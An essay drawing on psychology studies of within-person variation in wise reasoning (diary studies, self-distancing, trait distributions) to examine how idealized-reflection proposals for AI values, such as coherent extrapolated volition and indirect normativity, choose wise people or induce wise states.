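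The most useful evidence comes from outcomes other than the raters' scores. In the election experiment, 8 of the 25 students who had taken the Icelandic viewpoint signed up for a discussion group with supporters of the other party, compared with 3 of the 29 who had kept the American one. Students who reasoned more wisely were also more likely to sign up. However, the difference in sign-ups was not quite significant (*p* = .059), and students signed up by giving an email address, which didn't commit them to attending. Students who had taken the Icelandic viewpoint also described their political views as less extreme afterwards (*p* = .03). But this change was unrelated to how wisely they had reasoned (*r* = −.09), so the instruction may have moderated their views in some way that the scores don't measure.

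The four-week diary study compared how people expected to feel about someone close to them after a conflict with how they later felt. The two agreed more closely among people who had practiced self-distancing and whose reasoning had improved. Using the right phrases can't produce this agreement, because it depends on how people later feel, so this kind of test can distinguish better judgment from better writing. However, the result comes from a supplementary analysis, and people who deliberately try to feel as they predicted could also produce it.

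The diary studies otherwise rely on one side's account of each conflict. If Ruth kept a third-person diary for a month, her paragraph about the loan would probably score a little higher than before. A researcher would also have to ask Daniel to learn whether she handled the loan any better.

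## What a wise person is if wise reasoning varies

To choose wise people, we have to know what a wise person is, and this is hard to define because how wisely someone reasons varies. The same person can question her own assumptions on Monday and write an angry letter on Tuesday, and in some experiments a short instruction raised people's wise reasoning scores by most of a standard deviation. This variation could mean that people have wise moments but no one is wise in general. Psychologists who study traits such as extraversion faced a similar problem, and one of their solutions may work for wisdom too.

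### Traits as distributions of states

In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of states. Almost everyone is talkative at some times and quiet at others. If we asked a man several times a day for two weeks how talkative he had just been, a bar chart of how often he gave each answer would have a center and a spread around it. On Fleeson's account, the whole chart is his extraversion. An extravert's chart lies further toward the talkative end than most people's, but he still has quiet hours.

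The charts of two people usually overlap, so it is hard to predict which of them will be more talkative at three o'clock tomorrow, but much easier to predict whose average will be higher next month. Fleeson and Jayawickreme later developed this idea into whole trait theory, which adds an explanation of the states, for example by a person's goals and how she interprets a situation. The Berlin diary fits this account because single days agreed poorly, while averages over several days agreed much better.

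Wise reasoning seems to vary more within a person than the Big Five traits do. In a meta-analysis of 15 experience-sampling studies that Grossmann cites, 49 to 78 percent of the variance in the Big Five lay within persons, with an average of 65 percent. In the Berlin diary, an average of 81 percent of the variance in wise reasoning lay within persons, ranging from 66 percent for taking an outsider's view to 94 percent for considering other people's perspectives. By the Spearman-Brown formula, measuring someone's general tendency with a reliability of .70 would take five days of reports for taking an outsider's view and 37 days for considering others' perspectives. Grossmann warns that the questionnaires for wise reasoning are less well established than those for the Big Five, so these figures may underestimate its stability.

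Any list of scores has a center and a spread, so a person's center and spread are evidence of a trait only if they stay similar over time. The studies of wise reasoning described so far provide evidence about the center, but they don't show whether people who vary a lot this month also vary a lot next year.

### Character strengths over two weeks

Fleeson developed his account for broad traits such as extraversion, and it may not hold for morally valued ones. Older studies found little consistency in moral behavior, which gave psychologists reason to doubt that honesty or fairness is a stable trait. Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being*, tested the account on 24 character strengths, including curiosity, honesty and forgiveness. Their 199 German-speaking participants, 84 percent of them women and on average 26 years old, first rated themselves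 in general, then reported every day for two weeks how much they had shown each strength and how they had felt.

The general ratings agreed well with the averages of the daily reports, although participants varied a lot from day to day in most strengths. This fits Fleeson's account, in which a person has a stable average but varies widely around it. But the same people gave both sets of ratings, so their answering habits may have produced some of the agreement.

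Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman, who drew up the list of strengths, call some of them tonic and others phasic. People can show a tonic strength, such as kindness or curiosity, on almost any day. They can show a phasic strength, such as forgiveness, only when a situation calls for it. A low score for forgiveness may therefore only mean that nobody wronged the person. Wagner and Gander found that this distinction predicted both how much people varied in a strength and how closely their daily reports matched their general rating. Wise reasoning probably has parts of both kinds. Peterson and Seligman count modesty as tonic and judgment as phasic, and people can look for a compromise only when there is a disagreement.

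How much participants varied was also related to their general levels of four strengths, including perspective and fairness. So variability may partly be a characteristic of the person, as Fleeson thinks, although people who tend to choose the ends of a rating scale would also appear to vary more.

### Average, floor and fit

If a wise person is someone with a certain distribution of states, we still have to say which distributions count as wise. Her reasoning might be very wise on average, fairly wise even at its worst, or wise only when the situation calls for it.

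Suppose that Ruth wants advice about Daniel's loan and can ask one of two friends, Hanna or Omar. Both have kept a diary for nine days and happened to face the same kinds of events. The wise-reasoning scores run from 1 to 5, and we can assume they contain no error.

| Day | Event | Hanna | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late train | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | **Quarrel with a sister over their mother's care** | 5 | 3 |
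| 3 | Wrong order in a café | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Neighbor's loud music | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | **Colleague's accusation of taking credit for her work** | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Lost umbrella | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Long queue at the bank | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | **Friend's question whether to leave her husband** | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | Broken printer | 2 | 3 |

The three events in bold call for wise reasoning far more than the others. Hanna has the higher average, 3.3 against Omar's 3.1. Omar has the higher minimum, since he never scores below 3 and she scores 2 three times. Hanna's reasoning better fits what each situation requires, because she averages 5 on those three events and he averages 3.

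Now suppose Hanna's 5s and 2s change places, so that she is thoughtful about the umbrella and careless about her friend's marriage. Her average and her lowest score stay the same, but on the hard days she now averages 2 and Omar is the better person to ask. A distribution of scores doesn't show this, because it leaves out which situation went with which score.

Each standard suits a different purpose. A high floor matters most when one bad decision can't be undone, as with a child's guardian. Ruth has a single hard question, so she should care about fit. The average makes the most sense when we know nothing about the problems someone will face.

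A standard based on a person's lowest diary score, or floor, depends on the length of the diary. If her scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of nine will lie about 1.5 standard deviations below her average and the lowest of thirty about 2, so a longer diary makes her floor look lower. Using the score she exceeds on nine days out of ten would avoid this. If everyone's scores spread equally, the floor would rank people in the same order as the average, so it adds information only to the extent that people differ in how much their scores vary. A standard based on fit requires someone other than the diarist to judge what each event called for, since a humble person might see difficulties that others overlook.

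Hanna's 2 for the café is not a failure, because considering several ways a wrong order may unfold and looking for a solution that satisfies everyone would waste time. Grossmann makes the same point about more serious situations that are well structured, such as court proceedings or economic transactions. There, a long search for further evidence or alternatives can do harm, and the wise response may be to recognize this early and stop deliberating. Some of the within-person variance in wise reasoning may therefore reflect good sense. The Berlin diary probably contains less of this sensible variation than Hanna's, because participants wrote about the most significant challenge of each day, though on some days that could have been as minor as a late train.

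### People whom others call wise

Researchers can also look for wise people by asking those who know them. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, used newspapers and radio to ask the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate anyone they thought particularly wise, other than themselves. Of the 82 nominees, 47 took part, and the researchers compared them with 123 other Carinthians on three questionnaires. For the fourth measure, in which people think aloud about a life problem, they used a smaller comparison group of 47.

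The nominees scored higher on all four measures, by between 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations. On the think-aloud task, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group only about two times out of three. The nominees averaged 3.2 on this task, below the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale, and their advantage was only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary. The nominees also differed from one another about as much as the other participants did.

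The researchers interviewed participants about difficult experiences in their lives on two days, about two weeks apart. Grossmann apparently draws on these interviews when he reports low agreement between interview days, .30 compared with .70 between aspects of wise thinking. How wisely a nominee spoke in the first interview therefore poorly predicted how wisely she spoke in the second, and measuring her general level with a reliability of .70 would take six interviews.

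The kind of event discussed is more likely to have lowered the correlation than similarity among the nominees, whose scores varied. The first interview was about the most difficult event of the person's life and the second was about a conflict with someone, so the .30 doesn't only reflect the passage of two weeks. The figure comes from a conference abstract, and if it covers the 47 nominees, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to .54.

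Who counts as wise also depends on the measure. In the Carinthian study, two of the questionnaires correlated at only .26, so they would often pick out different people. But Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, describe an analysis in which raters judged interviews about life challenges by four conceptions of wisdom, and those ratings correlated at .70 to .80. Psychologists who disagree about which people are wise might therefore still agree about which of two people dealt more wisely with a particular challenge.

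### The situationist challenge

Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that findings in psychology undermine the ordinary idea of character. In experiments such as the one with the seminary students, something as trivial as being in a hurry strongly influenced whether people behaved well. Harman concluded that we may have no good evidence for character traits as people usually understand them, because we attribute behavior to character when the situation explains it. Doris allowed for local traits. A man may reliably be honest in exams and cheat on his expenses without being an honest or dishonest person overall. Both used this argument against virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that puts good character at the center of a good life.

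Jayawickreme and colleagues replied in 2014 by appealing to trait distributions. Single acts vary with the situation, but people's averages are stable, and a stable average is enough for a broad trait. The experiments don't contradict this. Being in a hurry could lower everyone's helpfulness by one point, a large effect, and the most helpful people would still be the most helpful. An experiment that puts each person in one situation can't show whether people keep their rank. Studies that followed the same people through daily life can, and Wagner and Gander cite two in which honesty, fairness, compassion and moral courage were highly consistent across time and situations.

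I think the reply succeeds against the claim that there are no broad traits, but it doesn't establish the kind of trait most virtue ethicists have in mind. They expect a virtuous person to act well reliably, including under pressure, which is closer to a high minimum than to a high average. Given the correlation of .20 in the Berlin diary, someone whose average is two standard deviations above other people's, in the top 2 or 3 percent, would still score below the general average on about one day in six. If measurement error makes up 30 percent of the variance in scores, that person's actual reasoning would fall below the general average on about one day in ten. So there may be people who are wiser than others in a lasting way, but few or none who are wise every day.

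Doris's local traits resemble fit, since both concern what a person does in a particular kind of situation. Some defenders of virtue now also look for consistency only within one type of situation.

### Why capable people fail in hard situations

Glück and Weststrate propose an explanation for why a person who can reason wisely sometimes doesn't. It distinguishes cognitive from noncognitive resources. The cognitive ones are knowledge about life and oneself, the ability to consider uncertainty and other perspectives, and self-reflection. The noncognitive ones are an exploratory orientation (wanting to understand things and being open to other views), concern for others, and the ability to regulate emotions.

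In a hard situation, a person's noncognitive resources determine how much of her cognitive resources she can use. The problem first puts her in an emotional and motivational state. If she is usually curious, caring and good at managing her feelings, she is likely to stay open and calm, so she can draw on what she knows about families, money or grief. Someone else may react to the same problem with anger or a fixation on his own side, and so make little use of what he knows.

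Glück and Weststrate argue, partly by elimination, that the variation must come from noncognitive factors, because people don't gain or lose life knowledge or the capacity for self-reflection from one situation to the next. This leaves out other sources of variation: some events are harder than others, a tired person may have less capacity available, and some of the measured variation is error. The self-distancing experiments are better evidence for their view, since a change of viewpoint improved people's reasoning without teaching them anything. But in the experiments on careers and the election, people who distanced themselves felt no better than the others, so calm doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

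Much of the other evidence is indirect. Empathic concern correlates at .26 to .39 with three wisdom questionnaires but at −.01 with the think-aloud task. Glück and Weststrate admit that nobody has tested whether life knowledge is related to wisdom, because everyone took it for granted. To check their model, they counted how many of its components each pair of existing wisdom measures shares. Across ten pairs, measures that shared more components correlated more strongly (*r* = .78). This supports their classification of the measures, but not the claim that emotions control access to knowledge.

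If that claim is right, it matters for choosing people, because a diary of ordinary days could rank them quite differently from how they would rank in a crisis. Many people are calm, friendly and attentive in easy situations, and Glück and Weststrate expect differences between them to become clearer as the situation gets harder. The results of Rudnev and colleagues fit this, since participants' humility varied most when they recalled having been wrong. The model also accounts for the excellent psychotherapist whose own life is in disarray, because her own troubles strain her openness and calm far more than her clients' troubles do.

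### Practical wisdom and the right amount

Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, criticize the common wisdom model for neglecting emotion and being vague about morality. They think an updated version of Aristotle's phronesis, or practical wisdom, would do better. Phronesis is a virtue that coordinates the other virtues. A person who has it recognizes what a situation calls for and can reach a measured decision when, say, honesty and loyalty to a friend conflict. Aristotle distinguished phronesis from mere cleverness. Lees and Young imagine a manipulator who is good at perspectival metacognition but has bad aims, and this person would have only cleverness.

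They also give emotions a larger role than Glück and Weststrate do. If Ruth is angry with Daniel, Glück and Weststrate would mainly ask whether she can manage her anger well enough to think. A follower of Aristotle would also ask whether she is angry to the right degree and for the right reason. If Daniel really had exploited her and she felt nothing, she would be missing something about the situation. Moral emotions also motivate people, and Kristjánsson and colleagues think this helps explain how someone gets from knowing what is right to doing it.

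For Aristotle, a virtue lies between too much of something and too little. Kristjánsson and colleagues complain that positive psychologists, who study strengths and well-being, usually assume that more is better. Their complaint also applies to any scale of wise reasoning on which a 5 for humility always counts as wiser than a 3. There is some evidence that a moderate amount of empathy is wisest. In a study that Glück and Weststrate cite, people watched videos of others giving advice and judged the advisers with intermediate empathy to be the wisest.

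It is hard to say how much humility, for example, a situation calls for. Critics have long objected that phronesis provides no definite procedure for making decisions, and positive psychologists leave it out of their lists partly because people disagree about how to settle conflicts between virtues. Suppose Hanna was humble in the quarrel with her sister but blunt with the colleague who accused her. To decide whether her bluntness was a lapse or the right response, someone has to judge whether the accusation was fair, and two sensible judges may disagree. Averaging her scores avoids that judgment, but it counts the bluntness against her even if she was right.

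## How proposals for idealized reflection specify people and conditions

Philosophers who describe a hypothetical reflection can imagine either better people doing the reflecting or better circumstances for it, and the main proposals differ in which they improve. Because the reflection is hypothetical, these philosophers cannot test candidates on many days, as a psychologist looking for a wise person can.

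### Selecting, amplifying and inducing

Selecting means choosing whose reflection counts based on a lasting quality of the person, such as wisdom. For example, Ruth would be selecting if she let Hanna decide about Daniel's loan because Hanna reasons well about hard problems.

Amplifying means giving the same people more to reflect with, such as knowledge, intelligence, time or a lasting improvement in character. For example, showing Ruth the café's accounts and teaching her to read them would amplify her.

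Inducing wise reasoning means keeping the same people, leaving their abilities unchanged, and arranging the situation so that they come close to reasoning as wisely as they already can. Ruth's friend does this when he asks her to write about the loan in the third person.

The earlier formula, in which a wise-reasoning score is the general average plus a person part and an occasion part, makes the difference more exact. Selecting means looking for people whose person part is high, and inducing means trying to raise the occasion part for whoever is reflecting. Amplifying may or may not raise the person part. For example, if Ruth had the café's accounts, she might only use them to build a better case against her brother.

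We can call help inducing if the person could have reasoned the same way without it on one of her good days, and amplifying if she could not. On some days Ruth does consider how the loan looks to Daniel, so an instruction that gets her to do it on a bad day is inducing. She never knows what is in his bank account, so telling her is amplifying. Extra time can be either, because a month lets Ruth learn more about the café and also lets her anger fade.

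Many real procedures mix all of these. In a jury trial, the judge dismisses candidates who seem unable to weigh the evidence fairly, which is a mild form of selecting. Expert witnesses amplify the jurors by explaining things they didn't know. The jurors then talk the case over in private, away from the victim's family and the press, which may induce better reasoning than they would manage alone watching the news.

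### Ideal advisers in philosophy

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this a full-information theory. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that dehydration makes milk hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead.

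Railton's conditions give the person all the facts and faultless logic but don't specify their mood or point of view. Ruth could know everything about Daniel's finances and still be furious with him, and she would meet the conditions unless her fury led her into a mistake.

Richard Brandt had come closer to specifying an occasion in 1979. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at an appropriate time. He excluded artificially induced feelings, such as relaxation, so that only the facts would influence the result. He might also have excluded self-distancing, because an instruction to take a distant view supplies no facts. But the instruction doesn't seem to work by relaxing people, since it didn't make participants in the careers and election experiments feel better.

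In the 1990s, Michael Smith drew attention to another choice, between imitating one's ideal self and taking its advice. In one example, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that if he imitated his ideal self and walked over, he would hit his opponent in the face with the racket. His ideal self, knowing how angry he is, would advise him to leave the court.

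Smith's distinction is useful when the ideal self is the same person in a better state. If Ruth were calm, she would phone Daniel tonight. But she isn't calm, and a calm Ruth who knew this would advise her to wait until the weekend. Someone who induces a better state in a person to find out what she should do therefore has to describe both the state she reflects in and the state she will act in.

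In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Valerie Tiberius bases her theory on wisdom rather than full information. Constructivists in ethics hold that a judgment is correct because it results from the right kind of process. Tiberius argues that for judgments about what people have most reason to do, people must be able to follow this process, and she uses a theory of practical wisdom to describe it. This requirement limits amplifying, since nobody can follow a process that requires knowing everything. It leaves room for inducing, though a process that takes decades to learn would amount to a change of character. Tiberius adds that a full defense would need a comprehensive account of wisdom, which isn't available, and she offers a method for developing one.

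### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some researchers who worry about future artificial intelligence have turned to ideal preference theories, which define value by what people would want under improved conditions, because they don't trust themselves to write down the right values for a very powerful machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends these theories as a basis for machine ethics. The best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), suggests that such a machine should work out what humanity would want after a certain kind of improvement and act where people's improved wishes agree.

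He describes the improvement in a short, deliberately poetic passage and then explains it clause by clause, sometimes with stories about a man called Fred.

| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B | Amplifying |
| "Thought faster" | With another week of thought, someone would find a simpler way to reach a banana; the clause also covers thinking smarter | Amplifying |
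| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing | Amplifying or inducing |
| "Had grown up farther together" | People develop through contact with others, so the machine shouldn't predict what they would become alone in a padded cell | Amplifying, with some inducing |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Fred has a say in which of his own desires count | Depends on what Fred wants |

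The remaining clauses concern how to combine the results from many people and whether the procedure may rewrite itself. Asked how the method would work, Yudkowsky says he is trying to approximate what would happen if someone reached into a mind and upgraded it. His examples, most of which amplify the mind, include inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and letting her grow up for another fifty years.

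The clause about "the people we wished we were" is harder to classify. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope would deepen over the years. If Fred had less hatred, he would be horrified at having wanted to kill Steve. The years of growth suggest a change of trait, in which Fred becomes a less hateful person. But Fred doesn't need to learn anything, because he already believes that killing out of hatred is wrong. Only the strength of his hatred changes, and he might be free of it on an ordinary evening when nobody has mentioned Steve.

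The choice between these readings affects what Yudkowsky calls distance, roughly how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wishes to her present self. He places Fred's case at medium distance, but suspects that people would consider it a short distance if they routinely modified themselves. People already change their states routinely. Ruth has calmed down after many quarrels, so on Sunday night she can probably understand that she will think differently on Wednesday, even if she doesn't like hearing it.

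Neither reading guarantees wise reasoning, because the clause refers to the person's own ideal. Ruth may wish she were tougher, with no patience for relatives who owe her money. Her ideal may also change with her mood, so that on Sunday she admires people who cut off their families and on Wednesday people who forgive them.

The clause about growing up together specifies people's conditions as well as how they develop. Yudkowsky wants to include the social influences that make people nicer, and he allows that the procedure may leave out others, such as the most appealing trash television. Conversation helped people reason more wisely in experiments by Staudinger and Baltes, so company may help on a single occasion as well as over a lifetime. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, applies the same approach to individuals. In its example,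 someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The talk gives him arguments, but it also changes his situation by giving him a patient companion.

Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean the possibility that a person's reflection could come out in several ways. His example is someone with a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. If Ruth would reach different conclusions about Daniel depending on the day she started, her extrapolated wishes would have spread, unless longer reflection made those conclusions converge. Yudkowsky would have the machine leave options open where spread is high, and stop and ask for help if it becomes too high. In his scheme, variation within people limits what the machine may do for them, but he doesn't propose starting the reflection on a person's better days.

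### Why Yudkowsky refuses to select

A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual or group might have a much better vision than everyone else, perhaps one that most people would share if they became wise enough. He answered that he wants to extrapolate what people would decide once they were wise enough.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine needs a standard of wisdom to look for wise people, and that it can get one only from people's own judgments. To avoid the circularity of asking people what they would count as wise if they were wiser, one can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask the people who are wiser by that definition to improve it, and so on. He says programmers who wrote in their own criteria for finding wise leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people weren't good enough, someone would have to extrapolate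 them too, and he sees no reason to do that for them and not for everyone.

This is a strong objection to letting programmers pick the wise, but it applies to conditions too. Programmers who wrote in their own idea of a wise state, perhaps from a psychologist's questionnaire, would also impose a standard. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" offers one possible solution, since people could say which of their own states they want to reflect in. Ruth might well ask the machine to ignore what she wants in the first hour after a phone call with Daniel. But she would have to be in some state when she made that request too. Yudkowsky says extrapolation has to start from the person's current self, which in Ruth's case varies.

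He does use selection in his fallback plans. If honest extrapolation turned out badly, the programmers could try again from an idealized generic human, or from an imaginary civilization whose members are all in the top bracket for niceness. He would allow about three tries, because trying many starting points until one gave a pleasing result would be gerrymandering.

Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted on it and answer only yes or no. The programmers would choose this person for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Yudkowsky recommends many safeguards but doesn't describe what state the judge should be in when looking. The judge would decide only once, about a future that is sure to contain something shocking. A tolerant person may be less tolerant than usual when shocked, so the circumstances of the decision could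 affect it as much as the choice of judge.

### One person in a specified environment

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace this kind of poetic description with a precise definition. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a machine's values indirectly, for example by what "a rational agent would value under idealized conditions" (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, Christiano's construction first models a single human brain mathematically, then specifies an environment in which that person could reflect for centuries. The person's eventual answer defines the machine's goal. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the machine can act on its best guess about how it would end, much as people can reason about a calculation they haven't finished.

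This proposal uses all the methods. The centuries of reflection and the extremely powerful computer that Christiano includes in the environment both amplify the person. Choosing one brain out of billions is selecting, since the person must at least be able to use such a computer sensibly. Few other proposals give a designer so much scope for inducing, because the designer must specify the full environment, including whether the person is alone, how she spends her days, and whether anything prompts her to look at a question from outside.

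The brain model also has to be built from data collected on particular days, so the simulated person starts out in whatever state she was in then. A bad mood would surely pass within centuries, but an early decision made in that mood, such as which advisers to simulate or which questions to drop, could shape everything that follows. Starting the simulation from several different days and comparing the answers would show how much the starting state matters.

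Christiano doesn't think his definition adequately solves the problem of controlling AI, but he claims it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. In *Indirect decision theory*, a post on his later blog, he defines how good a world is by how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. This definition specifies the person exactly but leaves the conditions open.

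### Bostrom's free parameters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defends indirect normativity on the ground that people have often been confident and wrong about morality, so anyone who fixed a machine's values directly would probably lock in some errors. He notes that coherent extrapolated volition has free parameters. One is the extrapolation base, the set of those whose wishes are included, which might or might not contain children, the dead, or animals. Choosing it is a matter of who has a claim to be included rather than who reflects well, so it isn't selection in the sense used here. The state in which those people begin to reflect would be another free parameter.

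Bostrom also considers telling the machine to do what is morally right, relying on its superior intelligence to work out what that is. This resembles selecting people for their ability to reflect, except that a machine replaces the people. He warns that there may be no moral facts, or that doing what is right may turn out badly for humans.

All these proposals appeared before the Berlin diary study of 2016, so none is a response to its findings. They mostly treat a person as having a single outlook that more knowledge and time would improve.

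### Strategies instead of people

In a May 2025 preprint, Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, the diary study's lead researcher, describe wisdom as a set of strategies. Some are rules of thumb, such as putting family first. Metacognitive strategies govern these by seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking for absurd results. The researchers would align AI with good strategies instead of the "right" values, because people disagree about values and because building in today's values could stall moral progress. They hope that human and artificial agents will instead keep adjusting their values toward a shared reflective equilibrium, in which particular judgments and general principles fit together. This approach specifies how to reflect without choosing a person, so it is closer to inducing wise reflection than to selecting wise people. But for training,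 they suggest judging a model's choices either against what a wise human would do or by whether its explanations are acceptable. To use a wise human as the standard, a developer would have to decide whether that means what she does on average, at her best, or on the day someone asked her.

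## The argument for inducing states rather than selecting people

On a common account of color, a thing is yellow if the right kind of observer would see it as yellow in the right conditions. Norlin (1995) points out that we can define what is good for someone in the same way, by saying who has to judge it and in what conditions. Selecting wise people is one way to specify who judges, and inducing wise reasoning is one way to specify the conditions. For colors we need both, because people with normal eyesight can't judge a paint in a dark cellar and daylight doesn't help a color-blind man tell red from green.

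People's reasoning varies so much from day to day that the conditions may seem to matter more than the person. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. Most of the variation in how wisely people reason lies within persons.
2. This variation is systematic, so it depends on things that others could learn about, such as features of the situation.
3. Someone can deliberately bring people into the states in which they reason more wisely.
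4. What people conclude in those states is a better guide to their values than what they conclude in other states.

Conclusion: idealized reflection should specify the states in which people reflect instead of selecting wise people.

### How little the size of the variation proves

The Berlin diary's raw scores support the claim that most of the variation lies within persons, but some other studies support it only weakly once we allow for measurement error. Even if the claim held everywhere, it would tell us little about whether wise reasoning can be induced. If people rolled a die every morning, all the variation in their scores would lie within persons, yet nobody could induce a six. Almost all the variation in fluency in Portuguese lies between persons, since people speak it about as well from one day to the next, yet a long course can make a beginner fluent.

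A large within-person share doesn't make selection useless either, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a foundation ranks a large group of people by their average diary scores and picks the top 1 percent. If the averages follow a bell curve, the people it picks will lie 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead is luck. The rest is a lead in trait, which counts for less on any single day because daily scores vary more than traits do. In standard deviations of single-day scores, the lead we should expect on a new day is:

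expected lead = 2.67 × √(intraclass correlation × reliability)

Reliability here refers to the averages the foundation used for its ranking. The table applies the formula to the diary and to two studies with more consistent scores.

| What the foundation knows | Berlin diary (.20) | American students, humility only (.41) | Situated scale, two years apart (.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's exact trait | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
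| Scores from nine occasions | 0.99 | 1.59 | 1.75 |
| Scores from one occasion | 0.53 | 1.09 | 1.28 |

Even with the diary's low correlation, nine days are enough to find people whose expected score on a new day is higher than about 84 percent of all single-day scores. They would still fall below the general average on about one day in seven. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the Berlin researchers criticize testing people's wisdom on one situation. By this calculation, the foundation would lose nearly half of its lead by testing them that way.

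The within-person variance also limits what inducing states can achieve, because inducing by definition only brings out reasoning that a person already manages on her good days. If error makes up 30 percent of the variance in the diary's scores, a person's true states have a standard deviation of .71 around her own average. Conditions that reliably put an average person into the best tenth of her days would then raise her reasoning by 1.24 standard deviations, slightly more than the foundation could gain with perfect knowledge. Under those conditions, someone whose trait puts her in the lowest 2 or 3 percent would reason better than the average person does on an ordinary day.

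These figures depend heavily on the study and on the share of error. If error makes up half of the variance in the diary, the gain from such conditions drops to 0.96. Among the American students, it would be about 0.95 if error made up 30 percent of the variance, and about 1.24 if it made up only 9 percent, as the pilot work on their questionnaire suggests. Selection with perfect knowledge would gain 1.71 in either case. So we can estimate from the variance shares roughly how much inducing and selecting could gain, but we need other evidence to know how much of that gain anyone can achieve.

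### Whether anyone has to know the pattern

In their abstract, Grossmann and colleagues call the variation in the diary "substantial and systematic." But the links they found with social events and emotions are of little use to Ruth's friend. A question about what she owes her brother is already about a social event, so he can't improve her answer by making the question social. The situational features researchers have measured also explain little of the within-person variance, at most about 14 percent in the studies that allow an estimate.

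The pattern may also differ from person to person. If Ruth reasons best after a walk and Omar during an argument, no single condition would suit both. Learning these personal patterns takes a lot of observation. Suppose a friend wants to find out whether a walk raises Ruth's score by half a standard deviation, and her scores vary as much as those in the diary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, he would need reports from about fifty days with a walk and fifty without, whereas he could estimate her general level fairly well from nine days of reports.

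A defender of the argument can reply that nobody has to understand the pattern if some instruction helps most people. A doctor can prescribe a drug that worked in a trial without knowing why her patients' symptoms vary from week to week. This is right, so the argument doesn't really need the premise about systematic variation. If experiments show that wiser states can be induced, it matters much less how much of the everyday variation follows a known pattern.

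### How strong the conditions could be

Grossmann and colleagues (2021) note at the start of their report on training that people tend to reason about personal conflicts with bias and little wisdom. This is encouraging for inducing wise states, because the questions on which people most need to know their own values are often personal, and their usual reasoning about them leaves room for improvement.

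The measured gains are less encouraging. Third-person diaries left a benefit of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations after the training, well below the 0.99 that the foundation gains by watching people for nine days. The units are similar in that the spread of scores in an experiment that tests each person once, like the spread of single-day scores in the diary, includes both lasting differences between people and their daily ups and downs. But raters scored the texts in the training studies, while the people in Berlin scored themselves, and nobody knows whether a standard deviation is worth the same on both scales.

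The lasting benefit is also the wrong figure for idealized reflection, because whoever describes the reflection can keep the conditions in place throughout. The gains of 0.7 to 0.9 that people showed while following an instruction are more relevant, though they come from small experiments. Idealized conditions could also be much stronger than one sentence from an interviewer. Ruth could reflect after a good night's sleep, with months to think, a patient friend to talk to and no reason to fear Daniel's reaction. Nobody has tested such a combination, and the gains probably wouldn't simply add up, since sleep and distance may both help by calming her down.

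However, a hypothetical selection can also be stronger than a real one. The foundation has to recruit its candidates, but a philosopher can imagine searching all of humanity. With the diary's correlation, the best one in a million would have an expected lead of about 2.2 standard deviations if the foundation knew everyone's trait, and 1.8 after nine days of observation, though nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out. An argument that imagines conditions far better than those in the diary should also allow for people far wiser than the top 1 percent.

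In the Berlin study, people were in better moods and more forgiving on days when they reasoned more wisely. The distancing instructions didn't improve people's moods, so induced states differ from naturally occurring ones in at least this way. The evidence on forgiveness comes from naturally occurring states, and it may not apply to induced ones.

### Reasoning well and valuing the right things

The most important claim for idealized reflection is that wiser states are a better guide to people's values, and psychologists have hardly tested it. Philosophers have a related argument about information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who would no longer want to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. Loeb would also stop wanting to see a certain man hanged if he learned that the man was the defense attorney and not the accused.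 In both cases the later wish seems better, and the information seems to be the reason.

A change of state gives people no such fact, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. But a state can affect whether people use what they already know, and Grossmann describes wise thinking as something that enables people to apply their knowledge to life's challenges. Ruth has always known that Daniel earns most of his money in summer. When she is furious, she doesn't think of this and demands full payment in March. Once she is calm, she takes it into account and changes her demand, for the same kind of reason that makes the thirsty man put down the glass. If wiser states usually change people's wishes in this way, those states deserve more trust.

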